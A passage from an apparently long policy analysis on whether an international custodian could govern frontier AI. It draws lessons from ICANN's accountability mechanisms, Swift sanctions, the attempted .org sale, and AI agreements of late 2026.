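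Swift's history also suggests that a custodian's home government has a great deal of influence over it, but so does any other government that can do it serious harm. Swift disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 because of an EU regulation and reconnected many of them in 2016, after the EU had removed them from its list. In November 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks again. Swift calls that decision regrettable and attributes it to the "stability and integrity of the wider global financial system", citing no EU regulation. The United States had tightened its own sanctions on Iran that year, and many foreign companies stopped dealing with Iranians to avoid punishment. American pressure is the most likely explanation for the suspension, though Swift does not mention it.

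The central banks of eleven large economies, led by Belgium's, oversee Swift together with the European Central Bank. Swift also lists the Bank of Russia and the People's Bank of China as members of a wider forum that shares information about this oversight. Some Russian banks were still cut off from Swift. An AI custodian could likewise have a board drawn from every continent and still have to obey the country where it kept its chips.

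### Whether a leading AI state would let go

The United States may have found it easier to give up its role in 2016 because it kept so much else. A government with a lead in AI could similarly let an independent body decide which models are safe to release, while keeping the data centres, the developers and the body itself under its own laws.

Other countries would have more reason to distrust this offer than the one over the root. Most of them could accept ICANN in California because Washington could hardly use its strongest powers over the root without splitting the network and losing those powers. Even so, Drazek, Carter and colleagues, several of whom helped to negotiate the handover, acknowledge that some governments want a treaty organisation to take over ICANN's work. A government could use its remaining hold over an AI custodian repeatedly, because the model would work as well as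 before if the government demanded early access to it or cut off a rival's customers.

A government is also less likely to give up control of AI in the first place because the models are valuable to use. American power over the root was procedural, and Washington hardly used it, but it has already used its power over frontier AI by suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. A government with the best models can also use them for intelligence, weapons research or economic growth. If it refuses to share them, customers may turn to open models, but that would hurt it much less than a split root would.

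Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose sole control of the root is worth 5 to a government, sharing it is worth 4, and losing it to a body dominated by rivals is worth −50. If the chance of losing it is q, holding on is worth 5 − 55q on average, so sharing is better once q is above about 2 percent. Now suppose sole control of frontier AI is worth 100, sharing it is worth 40, and a rival's victory is again worth −50. Holding on is then worth 100 − 150q, and sharing is better only if the chance of losing is above 40 percent. Governments in the lead are rarely pessimistic enough about their own prospects to prefer sharing on those terms.

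### The agreements of late 2026

Governments' actions in the autumn of 2026 fit this reasoning. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?*, published by the law firm Arnold & Porter that November, described the accord's commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

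The accord may lead to useful inspections, which are part of a custodian's work. But it is between the American government and American companies, and the government gives up nothing in it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is more international. According to The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI computing capacity.

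OpenAI and Anthropic joined both agreements, while Google and Meta accepted the White House's terms but not the Paris ones. So some leading companies will make promises to foreign governments that their own government won't make. These promises commit them to little as long as testing happens only where it is "appropriate".

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is very short. The root zone handover took two and a half years from NTIA's announcement, even though the government that held the power had offered to give it up and had set the conditions. Guterres does not control any AI models or chips, and neither Washington nor Beijing has made an offer like NTIA's.

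That could change faster than the record suggests. At the end of 2012 the United States was still defending its role in overseeing the root zone, and fifteen months later it announced that it would give up that role.

### A rival or an accident

Washington changed its mind partly because it feared an intergovernmental body would take over the root, and a similar fear might persuade a leading AI state to share control. This would be most likely when its lead was shrinking, because a government that expected a rival to overtake it within a year or two would have good reason to agree on limits while it could still influence them.

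The root zone was a single list, so giving it to ICANN kept it away from everyone else. But if the United States put its best models under a neutral custodian, China could still build its own. Fear of a rival would then be a reason for the United States to keep tighter control. It could lead to shared control only if the rival accepted the same limits and each side could check that the other was keeping to them.

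A serious accident could persuade both sides at once. Suppose, in the example above, that racing ahead alone adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which the leading government would lose 500. That lowers the average value of holding on by 50, so sharing becomes better once the chance of losing to a rival is above about 7 percent, down from 40. This assumes that sharing would remove the extra risk, for instance because the partners would agree to go more slowly. A government that expected the disaster to hurt only other countries would have much less reason to share.

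A shock can lead a government either to tighten its control or to give it up. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States wanted more power to stop outsiders from attacking it, so it made much greater use of financial sanctions, and it has kept expanding them since. The Snowden disclosures of 2013 helped push it out of its role over the root, because its own conduct had lost it the trust of other countries. If terrorists used a stolen or open model to cause a disaster, governments would probably tighten their control over AI. A disaster that began inside the leading country's own programme would give that country a much stronger reason to share control with others.

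## Whether the custodian can be held to account

Countries that agreed to share control of AI would still have to trust the organisation that ran the arrangement. Until 2016, the US government could pressure ICANN by threatening to give its contract to another organisation. The people who negotiated the end of US oversight wanted ICANN's users to have similar power over it, so they gave users ways to overrule the board, dismiss directors, take ICANN to arbitration and move part of its work to another operator. In the ten years since, users have never overruled or recalled the board.

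### Five groups and their powers

The Empowered Community has five members, called Decisional Participants. One represents the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, and another represents the managers of country domains such as .de. A third makes policy for generic domains such as .com, and includes domain companies, other businesses and non-commercial groups. The other two are committees, one for individual internet users and one for governments. The five members form a Californian non-profit association, which can enforce its rights in court.

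The bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted that May set a different threshold for each power.

| Power | Needed to start | Needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | One group and one supporter | Four of five, with no more than one objecting |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | One group and one supporter | Three of five, with no more than one objecting |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | One group and one supporter | Three of five, with no more than one objecting |
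| Remove a director nominated by one of the groups | That group alone | Three-quarters of that group |
| Remove the whole board except the president | One group and two supporters | Four of five, with no more than one objecting |
| Take the board to arbitration | One group and one supporter | Three of five, with no more than one objecting |

Any two groups can therefore protect the board by objecting. If the community wants to reject a budget or recall the board, two groups can also stop it just by missing the deadline, which counts as abstaining.

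Another rule stops governments from having two chances to influence the same decision. When the board acts on consensus advice from the governments' committee, the committee cannot vote on whether to challenge the result. The other four groups then need only three votes, even for decisions that normally take four.

If the board ignored a valid decision by the community, the two sides would go to mediation and then, if necessary, arbitration. ICANN would pay the community's legal costs, and if the community won, the board would have 30 days to comply. On paper these powers are strong, since few shareholders could force a company to pay for a lawsuit against its own board.

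### Arbitrators and a replaceable operator

Anyone harmed by a breach of ICANN's bylaws, including people and companies outside the Empowered Community, can also ask for an independent review by three arbitrators. ICANN and the claimant each pick one, and those two pick the third. The arbitrators can review staff actions as well as board decisions, and they should normally rule within six months. But they may not replace the board's reasonable business judgment with their own, and they cannot hear disputes over internet addresses or over who should run a country's domain.

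ICANN's bylaws called for a standing panel of at least seven trained arbitrators. Eight years later, in September 2024, ICANN published the names of twelve. *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (Murphy, 2024) reports that one was African and the rest were European or North American. Claimants had brought more than 20 cases in 16 years, and Murphy described ICANN's record in them as "not great".

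The reformers also made it possible to take the clerical work of the root zone away from ICANN. PTI, the affiliate that does this work, answers to a committee of its customers, with two members from generic registries, two from country registries and a liaison from PTI itself. If PTI fails to correct a fault, the committee can refer it to the two groups that represent those registries, which can start a special review. The review can lead to a working group on separation, which can recommend moving the work to another operator. ICANN's board may reject the recommendation, but the Empowered Community can then demand mediation and go to arbitration.

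Nobody has moved the work, and there is little sign that anyone wants to. A separate team also reviews PTI at least every five years, and this part of the system seems healthy. In September 2025 the board approved all four recommendations from the latest review, and by late January 2026 a planning group had given them the highest priority, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*. Registries send PTI requests and can measure how well it handles them, so they have a reason to complain and evidence to support their complaints. It is much harder to tell whether ICANN's board is making good decisions.

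### The petition of June 2026

ICANN's bylaws also require regular reviews of the whole organisation, covering its accountability and transparency, the security of the naming system, and the service that publishes details of who has registered each domain. These reviews began under a 2009 agreement with the US government. Drazek and colleagues explain that ICANN could cancel that agreement at any time, so the reformers put the reviews into the bylaws to make them harder to drop.

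By 2026 ICANN had for some time been postponing the periodic reviews its bylaws require. On 3 May the board approved a bylaw change that would suspend the reviews for up to two more years while a group of volunteers and board members redesigned the whole review system. As an ordinary bylaw change, it would take effect unless the Empowered Community rejected it.

| Step | Time allowed | Dates in 2026 |
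|---|---|---|
| A group files a petition | 21 days | 11 May to 1 June |
| Another group supports it | 7 days | By 8 June |
| Everyone discusses it at a public forum | 21 days | By 29 June, if it had got that far |
| The five groups decide | 21 days | By 20 July, if it had got that far |

The users' committee, ALAC, filed its petition on 1 June, the last possible day. Staff had originally given the deadline as 31 May and corrected it only on 29 May (emails in Wheeler, 2026, *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period*).

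ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) objected mainly to the delay. The last accountability review's report came out in May 2020. Under the amendment, the next review might not start for 27 months and would then take about a year, so its recommendations might not arrive until September 2029 or later. ALAC also complained that ICANN had missed its deadlines and was now changing the rules to excuse itself. It accused ICANN of putting the next round of new top-level domains, which should bring in a lot of money, ahead of its duty to be reviewed.

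ALAC then had a week to find one supporter for its petition. The council of the country-code group held a special meeting on Sunday 7 June and decided not to support it. Reynoso (2026) reported the decision in *ALAC’s Rejection Action Permission* but gave no reasons. The address registries asked their members for views and received none in favour, according to NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026), which appeared after the deadline. Nobody else offered support, and the petition lapsed at midnight on 8 June, Los Angeles time.

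ICANN's own staff prepared the certificate that ended the challenge to its board. Wheeler told the community's five representatives that staff would send it on their behalf unless somebody objected. The final document, Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026), lists the same Los Angeles suite for the community and ICANN's general counsel. None of this affected the result, since the petition had no supporters. But a community with no office or staff of its own would find it hard to mount a serious challenge to ICANN while relying on ICANN for its paperwork.

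Even a successful petition might not have achieved much, because it would have restored the old deadlines, which ICANN was already missing. To make ICANN start the reviews, the community would probably also have had to go to arbitration, which would again have required support from three groups.

### Why the other groups refused

In June 2025 ALAC had already asked the Empowered Community to make the board reconsider its May decision to put off the next accountability review indefinitely. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) called this the first attempt by any group to use the community's powers against ICANN. The request needed three groups in favour and no more than one against. By the deadline of 10 July, only ALAC had voted in favour and only the country-code group had objected. The council for generic domains had postponed its vote until August,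 after the deadline.

In its 2026 petition, ALAC complained that the other groups dismissed this request "without explanation", but the country-code group had published its reasons. It thought ICANN was stuck in a "vicious cycle" of reviews and should work out their purpose, number and workload before starting another. Most reviewers are volunteers with other jobs, and ICANN had still not fully carried out the recommendations of the accountability review that ended in 2020.

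ALAC also complains that ICANN has not carried out recommendations, including some from a 2018 review of competition and consumer trust, and concludes that somebody needs to investigate why. The country-code group's answer is also reasonable, since another report would be of little use if ICANN treated it like the others. In *Review of Reviews Cross Community Group (CCG)*, Sinha (2025) told the heads of ICANN's constituencies that in September 2025 the board had appointed two of its own members to the group that would redesign the system.

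At least one of the other groups in the Empowered Community considered the matter carefully, twice, and took the board's side, so the Community did not simply overlook it. ICANN would be very hard to run if one unhappy group could always overrule the board. Still, the board has now suspended some of the main checks on itself without needing anyone's active consent.

### What silence means

Changes to ICANN's most important bylaws, by contrast, take effect only if three of the five groups support them and no more than one objects. The groups have at least used this procedure. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes their first public forum, on a plan to have a new board committee handle complaints against ICANN.

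An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose one of five groups opposes a change to the bylaws. Each of the other four independently has a 20 percent chance of opposing it, a 20 percent chance of supporting it, and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing.

Under the rule for ordinary bylaws, the first group needs at least two of the others to join it and no more than one to side with the board. The chance of that is about 17 percent, so the board gets its way about 83 percent of the time. Under the rule for the most important bylaws, only one objection is allowed, and the first group has already made it. The change then needs active support from at least three of the other four groups and no further objections, which has about a 2 percent chance of happening.

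The board's chance of success falls from 83 percent to 2 percent when it needs active support, even though the groups' opinions are the same, because most groups do nothing. In reality the difference would be smaller, since the board would campaign harder if it needed that support. Needing three groups' consent for every minor amendment would also be frustrating, but the reformers could have applied the stricter rule to a change as serious as suspending the checks on the board.

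Budgets are even harder to stop. In the same example, the first group would need the support of three of the other four, and its chance of rejecting a budget would be under 3 percent. In the spring of 2026 the groups could also have challenged two budgets and a five-year plan, but none did. No one petitioned against a set of bylaw changes in 2023 either, according to Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023).

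### The attempted sale of .org

The most serious test of ICANN's independence from industry came in November 2019, when the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit company that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private investment firm. The price was $1.1 billion, according to The Star's *ICANN rejects sale of.org registry to for-profit investor group* (2020). More than 10 million names end in .org, and many belong to charities.

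The sale would have made PIR a for-profit company with a $360 million debt. In 2018 PIR took in nearly $95 million and gave away about half of it, mostly to the Internet Society. After the sale, lenders and investors would have had a claim on that money. ICANN had removed the limits on .org's prices a few months before the proposed sale, which presumably made the registry more attractive to a buyer.

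Under its contract, PIR needed ICANN's consent to the sale, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold it. The two agreed five times to extend the deadline while ICANN asked questions. ICANN received more than 30 letters about the sale, and protesters brought a petition to its offices in Los Angeles.

In January 2020 the California attorney general's office asked ICANN for information. On 15 April the attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the .ORG sale. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) quotes his complaint that "little is known" about Ethos and its proposed subsidiaries. He also promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. On 16 April ICANN and PIR agreed on the last extension, and on 30 April ICANN's board refused consent.

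ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) attributed the refusal to the debt, the loss of PIR's non-profit status, and the lack of proper consultation with the people who use .org. These are good reasons, and the board had spent at least a thousand hours on the question. But it had known about the change of status since November. The new factor in April was a threat to act from Becerra, the official who supervises ICANN. The trade publication Domain Name Wire suggested that ICANN may have weighed a lawsuit from Ethos against a fight with Becerra. One of its readers thought ICANN would probably have approved the sale if Becerra had stayed out.

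Drazek and colleagues, who helped to create the Empowered Community, give it some of the credit. They argue that the board knew the community could challenge an approval, and that this "cast a long shadow" over the board's discussions. But they also write that ICANN's legal staff had recommended the transfer and that the board chose to "concede" when Becerra intervened, which suggests that he was the more likely cause.

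The community has no power to reject ICANN's consent to the sale of a registry. It could have asked the board to reconsider or gone to arbitration, but the arbitrators would have had to respect any reasonable business judgment. Becerra could act faster and did not need anyone's vote. The result pleased most .org users, but they owed it to an official elected by Californians, and somebody with different aims could lobby the same office next time.

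### Winning a case against ICANN

The decision to remove the price limits from .org in 2019 also led to an independent review. Namecheap, a domain name retailer, brought the case because the new contracts for .org, .info and .biz let the registries charge any price. Three years later it won in part. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN on Namecheap decision it was a mixed bag* (2023) quotes ICANN acknowledging that the panel found it had not been open enough about the .org and .info contracts, and that its board should have made the decision itself.

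Namecheap had asked the panel to annul the contracts. The panel only recommended that the board review what had happened and perhaps discuss bringing back the price limits (Murphy, 2023, *IRP panel tells ICANN to stop being so secretive, again*). According to ICANN's announcement, the panel did not think it had the power to order price limits (forwarded to a mailing list by Samuels, *IRP Decision per Namecheap Challenge*). It could declare that ICANN had broken its rules and recommend a remedy.

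Only the panel's finding was binding, not the remedy. The board discussed the decision in January and June 2023, and the contracts stayed in force. According to ICANN (2024), the board was due to consider the decision again in November 2024, almost two years after the panel ruled.

Sophia Bekele thinks claimants who win independent reviews against ICANN typically gain little. She founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa, won its review and then failed to get the domain. Her CircleID article lists other claimants with similar results. An applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp was named the winner, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the applicant still did not get the domains. Bekele also describes a case over .persiangulf that lasted eleven years and ended in January 2026, when someone noticed that the claimant company had been dissolved in 2018.

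Bekele is not a neutral observer. She says that her case uncovered misconduct by ICANN's staff, but no court tried that claim, because a judge ruled on procedural grounds that she could not sue after telling the arbitrators she had no other forum. Her list leaves out the cases that ICANN won, and the claimant in the .persiangulf case could have told everyone that it no longer existed. Some claimants deserved to win on procedure and still lose the domain, since a flawed decision may reach the right result.

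Namecheap's case nevertheless supports her main complaint. The company was well funded and proved that ICANN had breached its bylaws, but it could not get the decision reversed. Bekele estimates that a review costs millions of dollars in legal fees. Few people will spend that much for a declaration that they were right, so many of ICANN's smaller breaches will probably go unchallenged.

### Who owns the name IANA

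Some of the safeguards from 2016 have been neglected. Anyone who took over PTI's work would need the right to use the IANA name and web addresses. If ICANN owned them, it could make it hard to replace PTI. The reformers therefore gave the name and addresses to a trust connected with the engineers who write internet standards, and set up a Community Coordination Group to oversee the trust.

In July 2024 the trust announced that it would transfer IANA's intellectual property to a new corporation. In *IANA Intellectual Property*, a letter to the chair of ICANN's board, Crépin-Leblond (2026) argued that the trust had broken the 2016 agreements by moving the property without the group's authorisation. He added that one person seemed to have signed a later licence on behalf of both sides, and that the group had never held the first meeting, at which it was supposed to adopt its rules. He presented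 these as concerns that need investigation, not as established facts, and asked for an independent legal opinion.

The engineers see it differently. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *ALAC Position on the Proposed Amendment to IETF IPMC Bylaws* wrote that the group's approval was not required, though it would have been good to tell the group. He called the matter "a huge time sink" and wanted to hand the property to somebody else. In an email forwarded in *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect* (Christopher, 2025), Russ Housley, one of the group's co-chairs, proposed consenting to the transfer while expressing displeasure at how it happened. He had not been able to find a time that week when all nine members could meet.

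This looks more like busy people forgetting a safeguard they had never needed than like a plot. Nobody has lost the use of the IANA name. But the arrangement was supposed to work if ICANN and its users fell out badly, and that would be a bad time to discover that the ownership was in doubt. Capture by a custodian's own insiders may often begin this way: the few people who still do the work make the decisions, and those who were supposed to watch them have stopped paying attention.

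### A registry in the hands of the courts

Outside control can also be strong enough to stop the custodian from working. AFRINIC, the registry in Mauritius that hands out internet addresses in Africa, tried in 2021 to take back millions of addresses from a company that it accused of using them outside the region. The company sued, and a court froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. By 2022 AFRINIC did not have enough directors to hold a valid board meeting, and in 2023 a court put it under a receiver. Its members tried to elect a new board in June 2025, but the receiver annulled the vote after allegations of fraud, and they did not elect one until that September.

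Existing addresses kept working, but for about three years nobody could properly govern the registry, and the rest of the internet community had no agreed procedure for replacing it. ICANN's independent review offered no remedy because it does not cover address disputes. An AI custodian would have much richer opponents. A company that disliked its decisions could sue it repeatedly, and if the courts froze the custodian's money or removed its leaders, dangerous models might go unsupervised for months.

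### Whether unused powers deter

Drazek and colleagues regard the lack of challenges before 2022 as a success. In their view, the groups' powers have an effect even when unused, because the board knows that three of the five groups are usually enough to challenge it and so avoids decisions that would provoke them.

This is plausible, and many good safeguards work this way. But a board that behaved badly would also have gone unchallenged if its users were too busy or too divided to act. The two petitions since then offer better evidence. Before the board approved the pause in 2026, ALAC had already petitioned once over the same reviews and had objected in writing. The prospect of a petition from one group clearly did not deter the board, probably because it expected the other groups to stay out, as they had the year before.

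The board may still be afraid of doing something that three groups would hate, but nobody can tell from the record, because the board has not clearly done such a thing. That fear would protect against a reckless board but much less against capture by industry or insiders, because the groups that would have to object may share in the benefits. Many members of the generic-domains group, for example, stand to make money from new top-level domains, so they have little reason to join ALAC in complaining that ICANN focuses too much on those domains.

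The powers are also awkward to use. A group that receives another's petition has seven days to decide whether to support it, and its members are volunteers in many countries who may need to consult their own members first. ICANN's *Rejection Actions*, a chart for the managers of country domains, warns that their council must "decide quickly!" at this stage. It also gives the number of groups needed for a rejection as three, although the bylaws require four for budgets and plans. If an official guide gets a threshold wrong, most participants probably don't know the thresholds well.

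Schaefer and Rosenzweig doubted in 2016 that ICANN's constituencies would stand up to its board, and so far the record mostly supports them. Still, ICANN has done nothing in the ten years since that would obviously justify dismissing its board, and the constituencies' powers, though hard to use, may matter in a real crisis. But each petition that lapses without a supporter gives the board more reason to expect that the next one will too.

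### Attorneys general and trusts in AI

OpenAI's restructuring also depended on state attorneys general. OpenAI began as a charity and later created a business under the charity's control. When OpenAI wanted to turn that business into a more conventional company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change. They let it go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted conditions. The charity kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and a safety committee stayed under the charity.

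As with .org, public officials extracted more from the organisation than its users or the public could have. They could do so because charity law requires them to protect assets that a charity holds for the public, and empowers them to investigate and sue. But they acted on one large transaction. Their offices lack the staff to judge every new model, and the officials answer to voters in two American states.

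Anthropic relies on a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can elect some of its directors, and the aim is for them eventually to elect a majority. This is simpler than ICANN's system, since a few trustees can act without first persuading two or three other groups. But the trustees have no general power to reject a particular decision, such as the release of a model. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. ICANN's users have stronger protection on this point, because its board cannot abolish the Empowered Community without the community's approval.
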